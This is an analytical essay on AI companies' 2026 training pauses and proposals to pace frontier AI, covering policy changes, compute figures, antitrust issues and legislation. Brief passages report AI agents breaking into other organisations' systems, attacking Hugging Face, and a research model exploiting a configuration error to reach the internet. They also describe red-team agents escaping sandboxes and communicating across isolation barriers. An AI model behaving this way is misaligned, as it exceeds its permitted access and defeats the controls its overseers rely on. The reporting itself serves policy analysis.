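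To show that people can resist, Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who describes technology as an open door, the same image that Dafoe answered. Neither of them settles whether people would refuse to walk through. Opposition to AI in one country could stop its companies, but Dafoe would expect companies elsewhere to gain the advantage unless the movement spread or governments agreed on common rules. Jedlička offers his historical cases mainly as illustrations and doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed. He has shown that gradual disempowerment would probably meet opposition, but a society can adopt a technology despite strong opposition.

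## AI companies that paused alone in 2026

Dafoe's selection argument implies that a company that holds back alone will lose ground to its rivals. AI developers often say much the same, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause partly for that reason. Yet by December, Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped or delayed some of their most advanced work without an agreement that their rivals would do the same.

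### The promise Anthropic withdrew

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

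Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies would be less able to study safety. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

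According to this reasoning, the field would move on without the company that paused, and that company would lose something valuable, which the policy describes as influence on safety rather than revenue. Influence and revenue are hard to separate in practice, since Anthropic needs money from customers and investors to do research on leading models.

Anthropic retained some promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines roughly as those able to compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are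 at least as good.

Neither promise covers the case that originally worried Anthropic, a careless rival close behind. The second promise amounts to "we will be careful if you are", which is what a firm in a coordination game would offer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix on competitors.

Anthropic also had a less flattering reason to change the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old version gave the company an incentive not to admit how capable its models were, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The old promise was also weaker than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who had pushed for the revision points out that Anthropic could always amend the policy, and that earlier versions included a warning that it might drop key commitments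 if other developers hadn't made similar ones.

Withdrawing a promise to pause is weak evidence about whether a company can withstand a pause. A company might be able to withstand a six-week delay and still refuse to promise a delay of unknown length under conditions it can't foresee.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The incidents led to some of the decisions below. Most of OpenAI's decisions concerned reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results. Anthropic's delay concerned pretraining, the long and expensive earlier stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data.

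| Decision | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Other research and work on products |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Security tests using AI agents |
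| OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Release of a smaller 6.1 model |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) give the details of the first two. OpenAI slowed down for two reasons. Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and on 7 August it found preliminary evidence that its then-unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, might be a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI uses that term for a model that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

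Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns, and that its risk policy had committed it to pausing once a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI therefore had the incentive GovAI describes to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, yet it declared Astra Critical anyway. It made the declaration public at a convenient moment, on 1 September, when it also announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. But OpenAI had already slowed work on the model in August, based only on preliminary evidence.

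OpenAI's next pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. According to the company's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found ways to reach the live internet and to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, barred internet access and resumed training.

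A company that pauses alone also decides for itself when it is safe to resume, and outsiders had to take much of OpenAI's account on trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

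OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 28 September because its researchers had safety concerns about the model, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The rest of the 6.1 series continued, and by late October Willison (2026) was writing about GPT-6.1 Terra, the second smallest of OpenAI's four model sizes, of which Astra is the largest.

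Anthropic moved more slowly at first. It suspended some training and evaluations in August, but said mid-month that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its latest report were followed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a role reversal, since Anthropic had once been the company with the pledge to pause.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it required before training and wanted time to meet them. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company might extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei conceded in his notes that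 smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some, but not all, of the lost time.

The February policy does not appear to have required this six-week delay. Anthropic had close competitors and did not claim that they all had strong safeguards, so neither of its remaining promises to delay seems to have applied. It delayed alone voluntarily, after declining to commit to pausing alone. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he presumably considers a six-week delay milder than a pause.

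### Computing power moved to other models

OpenAI says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for the cost. The company has some reason to stress this burden, because a pause looks more responsible if it sets back the company's own work.

The best measurement also comes from OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on how the company used its graphics processors, the chips that train models, after it restricted work on Astra on 7 August. In the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work the company analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline.

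These percentages imply that the total fell by just over 2 per cent. If Astra-class work used 100 processors before the restriction, it lost 59.2, and other work gained 85 per cent of that loss, or about 50.3. Since that gain was a rise of 17.2 per cent, other work must have used about 293 processors to begin with. The total therefore fell from 393 to about 384.

OpenAI cut its work on Astra, the model it was worried about, by more than half, but its reinforcement learning as a whole hardly shrank because researchers found other uses for the chips. As OpenAI itself writes, "compute remains valuable and flexible". The restriction on Astra therefore did little to slow OpenAI's research in general.

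These figures probably understate how much the whole episode set back research. They compare the weeks before and after 7 August, but OpenAI had already shut down an essential part of its training system on 20 July, which caused a sharp fall in reinforcement learning. The 59.2 per cent came on top of that. Much of the Astra work between those dates was testing new safeguards, so it was hardly normal research even before 7 August. The figures also measure processor use rather than research progress. A researcher who spends a week on a smaller model because she can't use the larger one may learn less while using just as many processors.

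OpenAI's researchers seem to have stayed busy. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot in that time and its researchers were using AI agents far more, so they might have run even more experiments without the restrictions.

OpenAI now uses other AI systems to monitor its models, and it estimates that this takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A set of experiments that needs 1,000 processors would need another 200 for monitoring. This extra computing will continue after the pauses end, but it is due to the safeguards, and OpenAI would have needed just as much if it had installed them without stopping anything.

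Experts consulted by Fortune put the computing cost of investigating the July attack at $4 million to $15 million. If OpenAI's reported annualised revenue of $50 billion is right, it takes in $15 million in less than three hours. The estimate excludes staff time and the value of delayed research, which may have been much larger.

### Customers, investors and staff

The few weeks' delay from OpenAI's August slowdown evidently did not make people lose interest in Astra. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, because demand for Astra was straining its computers. OpenAI presumably lost some sales as a result, but because it had more customers than its hardware could serve.

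Revenue is a poor measure of the cost of a training pause at first, because a company keeps earning money from models it has already trained. Anthropic's rapid growth in the third quarter, which includes the August suspension, came from models it had trained earlier. Any loss would come when the next model reaches customers later than it otherwise would have, and Anthropic's delayed model won't reach them until some time after January.

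Rivals' releases during a short pause are misleading for the same reason. A model that comes out in the second week of a competitor's pause was nearly finished when the pause began. Its developer might have released it a little early to take advantage of the pause, but would have had a new model to sell anyway.

Investors' reactions are also hard to measure. OpenAI was not yet listed during its pauses, so it had no daily share price. Anthropic disclosed its delay 11 days after its listing, so the offering price can't show how investors viewed the delay. OpenAI's own investment plans seem to have gone ahead. Its newsletter *Pacing our model development* covered the slowdown and also announced that OpenAI had joined a data-centre project of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio. OpenAI would probably have been more hesitant to join if it had expected slower training to become permanent.

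The evidence on staff mostly goes against the claim. Ghaffary and Metz, in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*, describe researchers who had left leading developers and publicly warned about the speed of AI development. One of them, Jacob Coxon, accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". In July, more than 1,000 employees across the major companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development. If these people are typical, a developer might lose more staff by racing than by pausing. They may not be typical, though, since researchers who leave for a faster competitor have little reason to announce it.

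Anthropic gave up some of its researchers' time. Mathur reports that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Their work helped fix problems that might have hurt the company more later, but many of them would otherwise have been working on the next model.

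Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial delay because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, of which six weeks would be roughly an eighth to a quarter. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* (2026) reports an estimate by METR that Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now loses as much progress as a delay of about 12 weeks would have then. This is a reasonable argument that the delay should set Anthropic back. But it is still a forecast, like Magruder's forecasts for the supersonic airliner, and nobody can yet compare it with the outcome.

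The claim that no developer can slow down alone is therefore false for pauses of a few weeks. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice and still had more demand than it could serve. But conditions favoured pausing. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so carrying on as before also had risks, including a second attack. Anthropic had just raised a record sum from investors. Each company chose what to stop and could start again if the delay became too expensive. The table also includes only developers that paused, so it leaves out any that couldn't.

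### From one company's schedule to the pace of the field

OpenAI and Anthropic controlled their own conduct for weeks at a time. It is much less clear that either changed the pace of frontier AI, although a developer in the lead could in principle do so.

Suppose the leading AI company is 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival and delays its next model by six weeks, while the rival keeps to its schedule. The world's most capable model then arrives six weeks later than it would have, and the company's lead shrinks to seven weeks. A second six-week delay has the same effect and leaves a lead of one week. If the company delays a third time, the rival reaches the same capability first, so the frontier is delayed by only one more week. The company has then paused for a total of 18 weeks and delayed the frontier by 13, the length of its original lead. A company that was already behind could pause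 for a year without delaying the frontier.

In this example, Anthropic's prediction that the least careful developers would set the pace comes true only once the leader has used up its lead. That fits the company's remaining promise to delay for as long as it has a significant lead. The example leaves out a good deal, including that rivals who copy the leader's methods would slow down with it and that those who win its customers could afford to speed up.

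Evidence of an effect on the field would have to come from outside the company that paused. The most direct evidence would be a rival's internal plans from before and after the pause, showing that it delayed its own training in response. A fall in the total computing power that developers devote to advanced training would also count, unless the freed computing power went to other projects, as most of it did inside OpenAI. A third sign would be that the best models available from any company improved more slowly than the usual variation would explain, but this would be hard to detect after a short pause. If the time between leading models normally varies from two to five months, nobody could identify a six-week delay from the release dates.

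The order of events can't establish that OpenAI's slowdown in August led Anthropic to delay its next model in November. Anthropic might have followed OpenAI's example, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. But Amodei explained the delay by Anthropic's own safety standards, and a summer of incidents at both companies could have made each cautious independently.

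The cost of a long pause is unknown and can't be estimated by multiplying the cost of a short one. In August OpenAI's researchers could switch to other models because there was still plenty of useful work to do on them, but after a year there might not be. Customers who will wait six weeks for a better model may not wait six months if a competitor already sells one. A developer would also have to keep paying for the computing power it had ordered. GlobalFoundries avoided the cost of keeping up by leaving the leading edge for good, but an AI company that pauses intends to return, and it has more catching up to do the longer it waits. Even OpenAI's hold on its largest training run ended within six weeks, too soon for a rival a few months behind to have overtaken it.

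## Attempts to slow AI together in 2026

While OpenAI and Anthropic were pausing on their own, people at both companies were asking for a way to slow down together. They began with a petition in July. Their chief executives then faced an obstacle in antitrust law, under which agreements between competitors to do less of something are highly suspect. By the end of November, each company had proposed limits for the whole industry.

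### The employees' statement

By the end of July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They thought AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to set the pace deliberately.

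The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, so that slowing down would be an option, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the only chief executive among the first 20 people listed on the website.

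John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Suppose the heads of two AI companies would each slow down if the other did, and each privately learns this about the other. Both may still carry on, because neither knows that the other has learned it. They can remove that doubt by both saying it in front of the same audience.

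This would be enough in a coordination game but not in a prisoner's dilemma, and the signatories' phrase about competitive pressure suggests that many of them thought they were in the latter. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within weeks, OpenAI had stopped some of its training for a fortnight, but it did not stop training altogether.

The statement also made public what employees feared, but it didn't show what their employers would do, because a chief scientist who signs a petition doesn't commit the company to anything.

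### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed that the industry slow down. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

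He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when people first called for it, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks that even an extra year or two of research on present models could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

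His first step is for every frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Embedded evaluators would detect violations, which any penalty depends on, but they would not impose penalties.

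In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This step deals with competition, since a limit on all the close rivals at once removes what any of them would gain by continuing alone. In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, so that the limit didn't give the lead to someone not bound by it.

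Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That is true if everyone slows down equally, but a company in third place might reasonably object that this protects the leaders' advantage. Japan faced the same difficulty with the naval treaty of 1922, which allowed it fewer battleships than Britain or the United States.

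*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dissented. Even one refusal among five leaders matters, because the others know that in a prisoner's dilemma the company that stays outside does best.

OpenAI had held a similar view since at least 2023, when it raised the possibility of an agreement to cap the yearly growth of frontier AI capabilities. It also expected that the world would eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In September 2026 OpenAI asked governments to "establish shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop".

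### Slowing down as a restriction of output

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. The classic offence is a cartel, whose members agree to produce less so that prices rise. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering joining one, explains that a pacing agreement can look like a cartel because competitors would be agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation.

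An agreement among companies to slow AI closely resembles a cartel. In the earlier example of a price war, an agreement to stop took each of five firms from −9 to 0, a total gain of 45. But those figures left out the customers, who benefit from low prices during the war. If ending the war costs them 60, everybody together is 15 worse off, and the agreement is a cartel. If ending it also spares the public 30 of expected damage, everybody together is 15 better off. The firms gain 45 in both cases, so a court cannot judge the merits of an agreement by how much the firms want it.

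Good intentions are a poor defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that existing exemptions, such as the one for cooperative research, give only partial protection. It also warns of legal problems with trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders.

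Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company), accusing them of agreeing to slow AI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs would still have to show an agreement, and praising Amodei's essay doesn't settle how much anyone will slow down or when.

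However the courts rule, the suit points to a problem with common knowledge. Companies can reassure one another only by making their intentions known, and these plaintiffs have used such statements as evidence of a conspiracy. The law also gives companies more freedom when they have less need for an agreement. In a coordination game, each company could announce a slowdown for its own reasons, and others might follow without any agreement. To escape a prisoner's dilemma, they need a binding limit and a penalty for breaking it, and rivals who draw those up together look much more like a cartel.

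Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks frontier companies have more room for collective safety work than the talk of a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. His view may not contradict Holland & Knight's much, since companies restrict output by agreeing on when to begin training but not by sharing a test for deceptive behaviour.

The companies nevertheless asked for an exemption, and accounts differ on how broad it would be. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety measures. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's phrase comes from business slang, where a moat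 is whatever keeps competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks.

The moat objection applies to some waivers more than others. If the leading companies only agreed to train their models later, a smaller competitor would benefit because it could catch up. But it might be unable to afford safety standards that the leading companies agreed on and every developer then had to meet. A waiver could permit agreements to delay training and forbid agreements on such standards, although slower progress would then hurt customers, who could still complain of a cartel.

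### The White House accord

President Trump rejected guardrails for AI within days of Amodei's essay. But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary.

Each company agreed to set up four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. Its own staff would monitor what its models can do and make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team would check that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator would check it again, and an independent committee of the board would receive all the reports. The signatories acknowledged that it might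 later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Nothing in the four layers limits how fast a company trains its next model, which is probably why Zuckerberg could sign the accord and call it "a significant positive step" after dissenting from the slowdown. The accord could help a later agreement by getting each company used to outside checks. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not establish a common auditor or a single way of testing, so two companies could pass their audits while meeting quite different standards. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

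On the same day, Trump ordered the government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The new name matters little, but a legal definition could determine which developers a future law covers.

### A waiting period for new models

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation. They would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them in detail:

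1. Companies would assess the risks before they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or a licensed outside body would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
3. Companies would admit independent evaluators with access close to that of employees.
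4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could halt the training or deployment of a model above a given level of capability if its safeguards did not match.

States could pass stricter laws in many areas, and a company that followed every rule would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

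The fourth principle is the newest. Unlike a pause, it would let researchers keep working with the older model during the wait, so they would lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. Suppose the next generation takes 240 days of research with the older model's help, and the new model makes research *s* times as fast. A wait of *w* days, up to 240, then delays the next generation by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

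| Speed of research with the new model | Time to next generation without a wait | With a 90-day wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 218 days | 226 days | 8 days |
| 2 times | 120 days | 165 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 24 days | 105 days | 81 days |

Under the rule, a model that speeds up research only a little would delay its developer by about a week. Without the rule, a model that made research ten times as fast would lead to a successor within a month, and the rule would more than quadruple that time. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is fair because the rule slows development most when research is fastest.

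Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version on itself, exempting safety and security work. In the bottom row of the table, 14 days would delay the next generation by less than two weeks.

A law would have to specify what triggers the waiting period. If only a large jump in capability did, a company could avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models. The law would also have to define the research that a new model can't be used for. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, and plenty of that code presumably helps with both safety and capability research.

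### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They think that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

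Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI has to make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". This complaint fits a coordination game. They also write that shared standards would keep more cautious developers from suffering a competitive disadvantage, which would remedy a prisoner's dilemma. In either case, the companies first need a measure of capability that they all accept.

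OpenAI suggests doing this mainly with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). If a model gives the words that actually came next probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>n</sub>, its perplexity is (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/n</sup>. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has begun to publish its own progress on it.

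On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress. He admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. One reason is that models read text in pieces called tokens, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Two equally good models might each give a 100-word passage a probability of 4<sup>−100</sup>. If the first divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 200, their perplexities are 4 and 2, so the second looks twice as good. Measuring per letter would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

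Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't measure improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company at its perplexity limit could keep making its models more capable by teaching them to reason for longer. Naval powers did something similar when they moved from battleships to cruisers. Altman and Brockman would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would help, but the companies could also disagree about each extra test.

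Perplexity is also a strange way to compare a model with people, because someone who is bad at guessing the next word in a newspaper may be an excellent chemist. Applying the first principle would need a definition of "how smart" that covered both models and people. Altman himself calls the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

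For the first threshold, OpenAI would look mainly at monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes this as a response to the growing difficulty of tracking models' behaviour. Monitorability is more closely related to the actual danger than a score for predicting text. Amodei's waiting period is a cruder measure, but anyone can check whether it has passed.

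### Who would set the pace

Critics have accused Amodei of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and argues that a few companies racing for market share without constraints are likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

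Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, distrusts the regulator instead. Freedom Bunker reports that he thinks Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects rules for companies with large legal teams to end up protecting those companies. Unlike Karpf's complaint, which supports laws that Anthropic doesn't write, Le Pogam's is a reason to have fewer laws.

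Karpf's objection applies more to the September essay than to the November one. By November, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), Amodei was arguing that self-regulation is not enough, and that a single company outside the rules could endanger the public even if most were careful. His rules would exempt small developers. He also wants to keep stricter state laws and ordinary liability, which a company seeking protection would be more likely to try to escape. Le Pogam still has a point about developers that grow, because the rules would first apply to a new company just as it began to threaten the leaders, which would have had years to adapt to them.

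Others think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar replied to Amodei's essay that blog posts are nice but "Laws are better". A permanent ban would avoid arguments about how many days to wait, but Casar and Sanders would face OpenAI's problem of defining how capable is too capable.

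In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz attacks Amodei's broader strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. If he is right, competition for staff can reward caution, even though competition for customers can punish it. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up everyone else.

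Mowshowitz considers that a bad trade-off, because he thinks that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" and that rivals copy its speed as well as its safety. He also suspects that some recruits cite a safety practice as a reason for joining because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. That would mislead the other companies about what attracts staff, though usually in a way that helps safety.

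### Verification, coverage and enforcement

| Measure | Who is bound | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| July statement | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal teams and an outside auditor or evaluator | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic, voluntarily | Mainly Anthropic | No legal penalty |
| Amodei's five principles | Companies at or near the frontier | An agency or licensed body, and embedded evaluators | The authorities could halt training, use or release |
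| OpenAI's limits | Frontier developers | Not settled | Not settled |

Voluntary delays are particularly hard to check. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that its six-week delay had happened, since outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the training start. But Anthropic had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, so investors could have known about it before the listing. Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which makes it likely that Anthropic did move something.

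A compulsory waiting period would be easier to verify, because an evaluator would need only the date training ended and a record of which models the researchers used afterwards, not knowledge of the company's original plans. The company holds this information internally, so the fourth principle depends on the third. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but an industry-wide rule would require them at every frontier developer, including reluctant ones.

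The companies that endorsed the idea of a slowdown haven't visibly slowed their releases so far. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, although Hassabis had backed a version of Amodei's September plan. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, though by the end of November it was holding back the general release of others until it could detect misuse better. The companies had promised very little and had presumably trained most of these models before September, so the releases are weak evidence that anybody broke their word.

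### The lead over China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, which is one reason Amodei gives for rejecting a pause altogether. In the middle row of the table above, a 90-day wait delays each generation by 45 days. If Chinese developers did not wait but otherwise kept pace, they would erase a six-month American lead, the lower end of Amodei's estimate, in four generations, or a little under two years. In the bottom row, they would erase nearly all of it in two generations, or about seven months.

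The objection is therefore strongest in the situation for which Amodei designed the rule, when a new model speeds up research most. Waiting then does the most to keep people in control, but it also makes American developers lose the most ground. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, since Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down too. If Congress let the agency shorten the waiting period as well as extend it, American developers might also have to wait only until a new model had passed its tests.

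Amodei proposes combining the domestic rules with limits on chip exports to China. Those limits might preserve the lead for longer, but they fit badly with his third step, in which the United States seeks China's cooperation. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it wouldn't slow AI development.

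For that, China's leaders would have to prefer a slower race to a faster one they might win, and a plan to keep advanced chips from them gives them little reason to. The nearest equivalent to Charles Evans Hughes's offer to scrap American battleships might be an offer to relax the chip controls, but Amodei wants the United States to keep them in place.
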